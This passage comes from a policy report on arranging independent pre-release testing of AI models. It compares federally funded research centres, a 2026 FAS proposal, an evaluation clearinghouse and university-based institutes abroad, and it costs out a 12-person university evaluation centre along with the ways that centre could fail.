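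The last row of the table describes a contract with an organisation rather than a loan of one person. A federally funded research and development centre, or FFRDC, is a laboratory that the US government pays for and an outside body runs. Federal rules give these centres more access to government and company data than ordinary contractors get. In return, the centres must avoid conflicts of interest and may not use that access to compete with private companies.

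MIT has run one of these centres, Lincoln Laboratory, since 1951. According to MIT News' *MIT Lincoln Laboratory is a workhorse for national security*, the university charges the government its costs but no fee. The current contract lasts five years, with an option for five more. ExecutiveGov's *MIT Books $12.2B Air Force Contract for Lincoln Lab R&D Center Operation* puts its value at $12.21 billion up to March 2030.

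Carnegie Mellon runs a smaller centre, the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), which works on software, AI and cybersecurity. Its contract is worth up to $1.5 billion and runs until June 2030, according to ExecutiveGov's *Carnegie Mellon University Books $1.5B Contract for DOD R&D*. The university says in *Renewed Mission* that SEI has also set up a team to respond to security incidents involving AI.

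Long contracts solve the maintenance problem that grants create, because the centre can keep engineers for years, but new projects still take time to start. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DoW Project Sponsor Guide* (2026) sets out the steps for officials in the Department of War, the administration's current name for the Department of Defense. The official and the laboratory first agree on a broad technical summary, a cost estimate and a statement of the work. The project can't begin until an Air Force contracting office approves it, which takes about 23 business days if the project is unclassified or 25 if it is classified.

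Twenty-three business days is about a month, so an official who waited for a model to arrive before starting the paperwork could use up nearly all of the 30 days of early access that Executive Order 14409 allows.

The government can avoid this by opening one broad project in advance. At Lincoln Laboratory, the official and the researchers can agree between themselves to change the detailed work, as long as it stays within the project's broad summary. A project called "testing AI models for hacking ability" could therefore cover every new model for several years. The government can stop funding the project at any time, and the official in charge reviews the laboratory's work every year.

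Air Force contracting can speed up, too. Collins reports in *Strategic Services' branch receives contracting unit award for 2025* that the office cut the time to award work under a third centre's contract, held by the non-profit MITRE, from four months to one week.

But hiring a university-run laboratory would not necessarily bring in the university's professors, because both laboratories have their own staff, most of whom do not teach. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *2025 Impact Report* (2026) lists information extraction among six core competencies, but the others include sensors, communications and advanced electronics, so the laboratory is hardly a language-processing group. An official who wanted the people behind a university benchmark would have to make sure that the contract included them.

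### Two proposals from 2026

In October 2026, Mingyan Liu proposed Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute, a MITRE centre and a centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses as outside assessors. All four are federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) that work for the Defense Department. The full plan appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026).

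Under the plan, government agencies would write the classified tests. When a developer volunteered a model, the Defense Department would assign it to one of the centres, and the developer would give the centre access directly. The centre would run the tests on isolated computers and keep complete logs. For each standard, it would report in a classified document that the model exceeded the threshold, that it did not, or that the results were inconclusive. The NSA's director would still make the final decision.

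Liu estimates the cost at $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. The centres would need 38 to 58 staff for 15 to 30 evaluations a year. About half would run the tests, and the rest would build secure computing systems or write reports.

| Liu's estimate | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost after the first year | $20 million | $50 million |
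| Staff | 38 | 58 |
| Evaluations a year | 15 | 30 |
| Cost per staff member | $526,000 | $862,000 |
| Cost per evaluation | $1.3 million | $1.7 million |

The last two rows follow from the others. The plan would cost two to five times CAISI's budget, although Liu calls the staff estimate "very general and hypothetical". Congress limits the Defense Department to buying 6,053 staff years from these centres, and the plan would use less than 1% of that.

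Liu favours the centres mainly because they are independent. They can take little outside work, so AI companies don't control their income and the centres have no stake in the result. Liu considered CAISI for the job but judged its budget too small for it to produce enough evaluations within 30 days. The plan also leaves out ordinary academics, who lack the clearances and secure buildings.

The argument is right about the companies but weaker about the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would also pay the assessors. A centre that found fault with the NSA's tests would be criticising its own sponsor. Liu concedes that the centres are "not perfectly insulated" but considers them better than having one agency both set and apply the standard.

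They also have some relevant experience. Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and OpenAI Recommend Ways To Evaluate Large Language Models* describes a joint paper recommending that evaluators use realistic, complex security tasks. SEI would have to disclose such collaboration before it assessed an OpenAI model. In July 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* announced that another national laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, had helped build a system for testing AI agents in electricity networks.

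*A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, also published by the Federation of American Scientists, argues for a new FFRDC at the Commerce Department, partly on the grounds that SEI's defence work does not include the broad evaluation of advanced models that NIST needs. The two proposals are compatible, because Liu wants only classified tests of hacking ability. But the existing centres are not an obvious choice for tests involving chemistry or persuasion.

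Recent centres took roughly 12 to 18 months to set up. To create a new one, the Commerce Department would have to show that nobody else could meet the need, publish at least three notices over 90 days and choose an operator. A small version with dozens of researchers might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. SEI, the proposal's model for a larger version, has about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million.

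The Federation of American Scientists' September proposal, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), deals with a different problem, which is that developers choose their own outside testers. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from participating developers and assign auditors to companies. Developers could no longer pick a lenient auditor or drop one that found problems.

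A university group could benefit from this if the accreditation rules allowed it to apply. It would get money and access without negotiating with each company. But the fees are voluntary, so a developer that expected a bad report could stay out. The group would also need permanent staff ready to take an audit whenever the clearinghouse assigned one.

A clearinghouse may also be more elaborate than a small industry needs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out, in a comment on a different plan for outside assessors, that there are only about five leading developers. With so few, government staff might do the work faster than a new market of private firms. This favours a few permanent teams, which could be in the government or at universities.

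### Countries that started with universities

When Singapore set up its safety institute in May 2024, the government gave the role to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. The centre had opened in 2022 with S$50 million of public money. That money also pays for research on subjects such as privacy, so the safety institute's share is unclear. The number of people who work on testing is also unclear.

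Its main published tests are joint exercises with other governments. Singapore led one, published in June 2025, on whether models' safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. The teams tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. Language-processing groups are well suited to this work. Singapore also led the part of the July 2025 agent exercise that covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

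India spread the work across many institutions. It announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025 as a central body that would work with universities and other partners. The national AI programme had set aside ₹20.46 crore (about $2.4 million) for safe and trusted AI, or 0.2% of its total budget. Early projects included one at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur on making models forget information and one at the National Institute of Technology Raipur on reducing bias. The network is better known for tools like these than for published tests of particular models, and its total staff numbers are unclear.

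Neither country is publicly known to have tested an unreleased model. This may have little to do with the university setting, because neither country is home to a leading developer and both have less influence over the companies than the US government does. Singapore shows that a university can host a national institute and lead international tests, but neither case shows whether a university can test a confidential model at short notice.

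### A centre of 12 people

A small centre at an American university could fill that gap. In the design below, the university runs the centre under a five-year procurement contract with CAISI. Salaries and costs are assumptions unless a source is cited.

| Role | People | Salary each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director with experience of running evaluations | 1 | $260,000 | $260,000 |
| Engineers who build, run and repair tests | 5 | $190,000 | $950,000 |
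| Researchers in test design and statistics | 2 | $170,000 | $340,000 |
| Specialists, one in cybersecurity and one in chemistry or biology | 2 | $180,000 | $360,000 |
| Security manager | 1 | $170,000 | $170,000 |
| Project manager | 1 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| **Total** | **12** | | **$2.2 million** |

Engineers are the largest group because universities tend to neglect maintenance work. The university would have to accept paying an engineer more than many associate professors earn in nine months.

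| Yearly cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries | As above | $2.20 million |
| Benefits | 30% of salaries | $0.66 million |
| Fees for running models | Six rounds at $160,000 | $0.96 million |
| Equipment, secure rooms and outside experts | Rough allowance | $0.40 million |
| University overheads | 50% of the costs above | $2.11 million |
| **Total** | | **$6.33 million** |

The $160,000 is the earlier estimate for testing four models at ten times the usual token costs. The same amount would cover long attempts and extra runs on one new model.

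The total is about $528,000 per person, close to the low end of Liu's estimate. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reported the launch of AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. AVERI sought $13 million to pay for 14 staff for two years, or about $464,000 per person a year. It does not plan its budget around large agent tests, so a somewhat higher figure for the centre is reasonable.

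The centre would cost 63% of CAISI's current $10 million, so Congress would have to provide new money. A British version at the same cost would take about 7% of the AI Security Institute's £66 million.

To keep response times short, the contract should include a list of pre-approved tests, so that CAISI can request testing of a new model with a message instead of a new agreement. The centre would send preliminary results after five working days and a full report after ten. Staff would spend the first two days checking that the tests worked with the new model and the next two on elicitation. They would start the full runs on the fifth day, and by the ninth they would be reading transcripts and writing the report.

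That is about as fast as the British institute's quickest rounds in 2024, so the promise should cover only tests the centre has already rehearsed. A test in a new field takes much longer. FedScoop reported that Scale and the American centre announced their partnership in February 2025 and published its first benchmark, a set of 600 chemistry questions, 20 months later.

Six rounds a year would leave time for other work. If the ten technical staff, including the director, each worked 44 weeks a year, they would have 440 weeks between them. Six two-week rounds would take 120 of those weeks, even if everyone took part. Another 88 weeks, or 20%, could go to the staff's own research, which would help the centre recruit academics. That would leave 232 weeks for building and repairing tests.

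CAISI would negotiate access to models with their developers and name the centre in each agreement, so the university would not have to approach each company. Each model would stay on its developer's computers. Only named staff could use it before release, and they would agree not to consult for any AI developer during the contract or for a year afterwards. Doctoral students could work on public models and practice tasks but would not get early access.

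Versions without safeguards need tighter rules. The centre would run their hacking tests only on computers with no internet connection. An engineer with authority to stop the test would be on call throughout, including at weekends. With five engineers, each would be on call one week in five. Classified tests would stay with an FFRDC or a government agency, because clearances and secure buildings would make the centre slower and more expensive.

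The centre could publish its methods and some sample tasks at any time, but would keep private any tasks it planned to reuse. It could publish results on a model once the developer had released that model. CAISI would have 30 days to remove details that could help someone cause harm, but could not block a result because it was embarrassing. An outside panel with the necessary clearance would settle disputes. The contract should include these rules, because academics would have little bargaining power after the first unwelcome result.

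### How the centre could fail

The university, CAISI and the developers could each make the centre useless without anyone formally closing it. An official should watch for the following signs in the first two years.

| How it fails | Early signs |
|---|---|
| It turns into an ordinary research group | Staff announce new benchmarks while last year's tests no longer run |
| Its engineers leave for companies | A job stays empty for three months, or only one person can run an important test |
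| Developers stop cooperating | Models arrive days before release, or only with every safeguard on |
| Contract paperwork causes delays | A model arrives before anyone has approved the tests |
| CAISI doesn't trust the results | Its staff repeat every test, or never ask about the reports |
| The centre avoids upsetting its funder | Reports become vaguer after review, or unwelcome results stay unpublished |
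| A test causes harm outside the university | Staff skip rehearsals of the shutdown procedure, or run agents with nobody on call |

Losing engineers is probably the most likely failure, because the centre would pay about as much as the top of CAISI's range, which is still much less than AI companies pay. If two engineers left at once, the centre would lose 40% of the people who keep the tests working. The contract could reduce the damage by requiring two people to know how to run each test and giving CAISI a working copy.

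CAISI could also try the arrangement before paying for all of it. It could ask the university to run existing tests on a newly released public model within ten working days, then compare the results with its own. The trial would need no secret access and cost little more than staff time and model fees. If the university missed the deadline twice, CAISI could pay it only to build tests, and government staff could run them.
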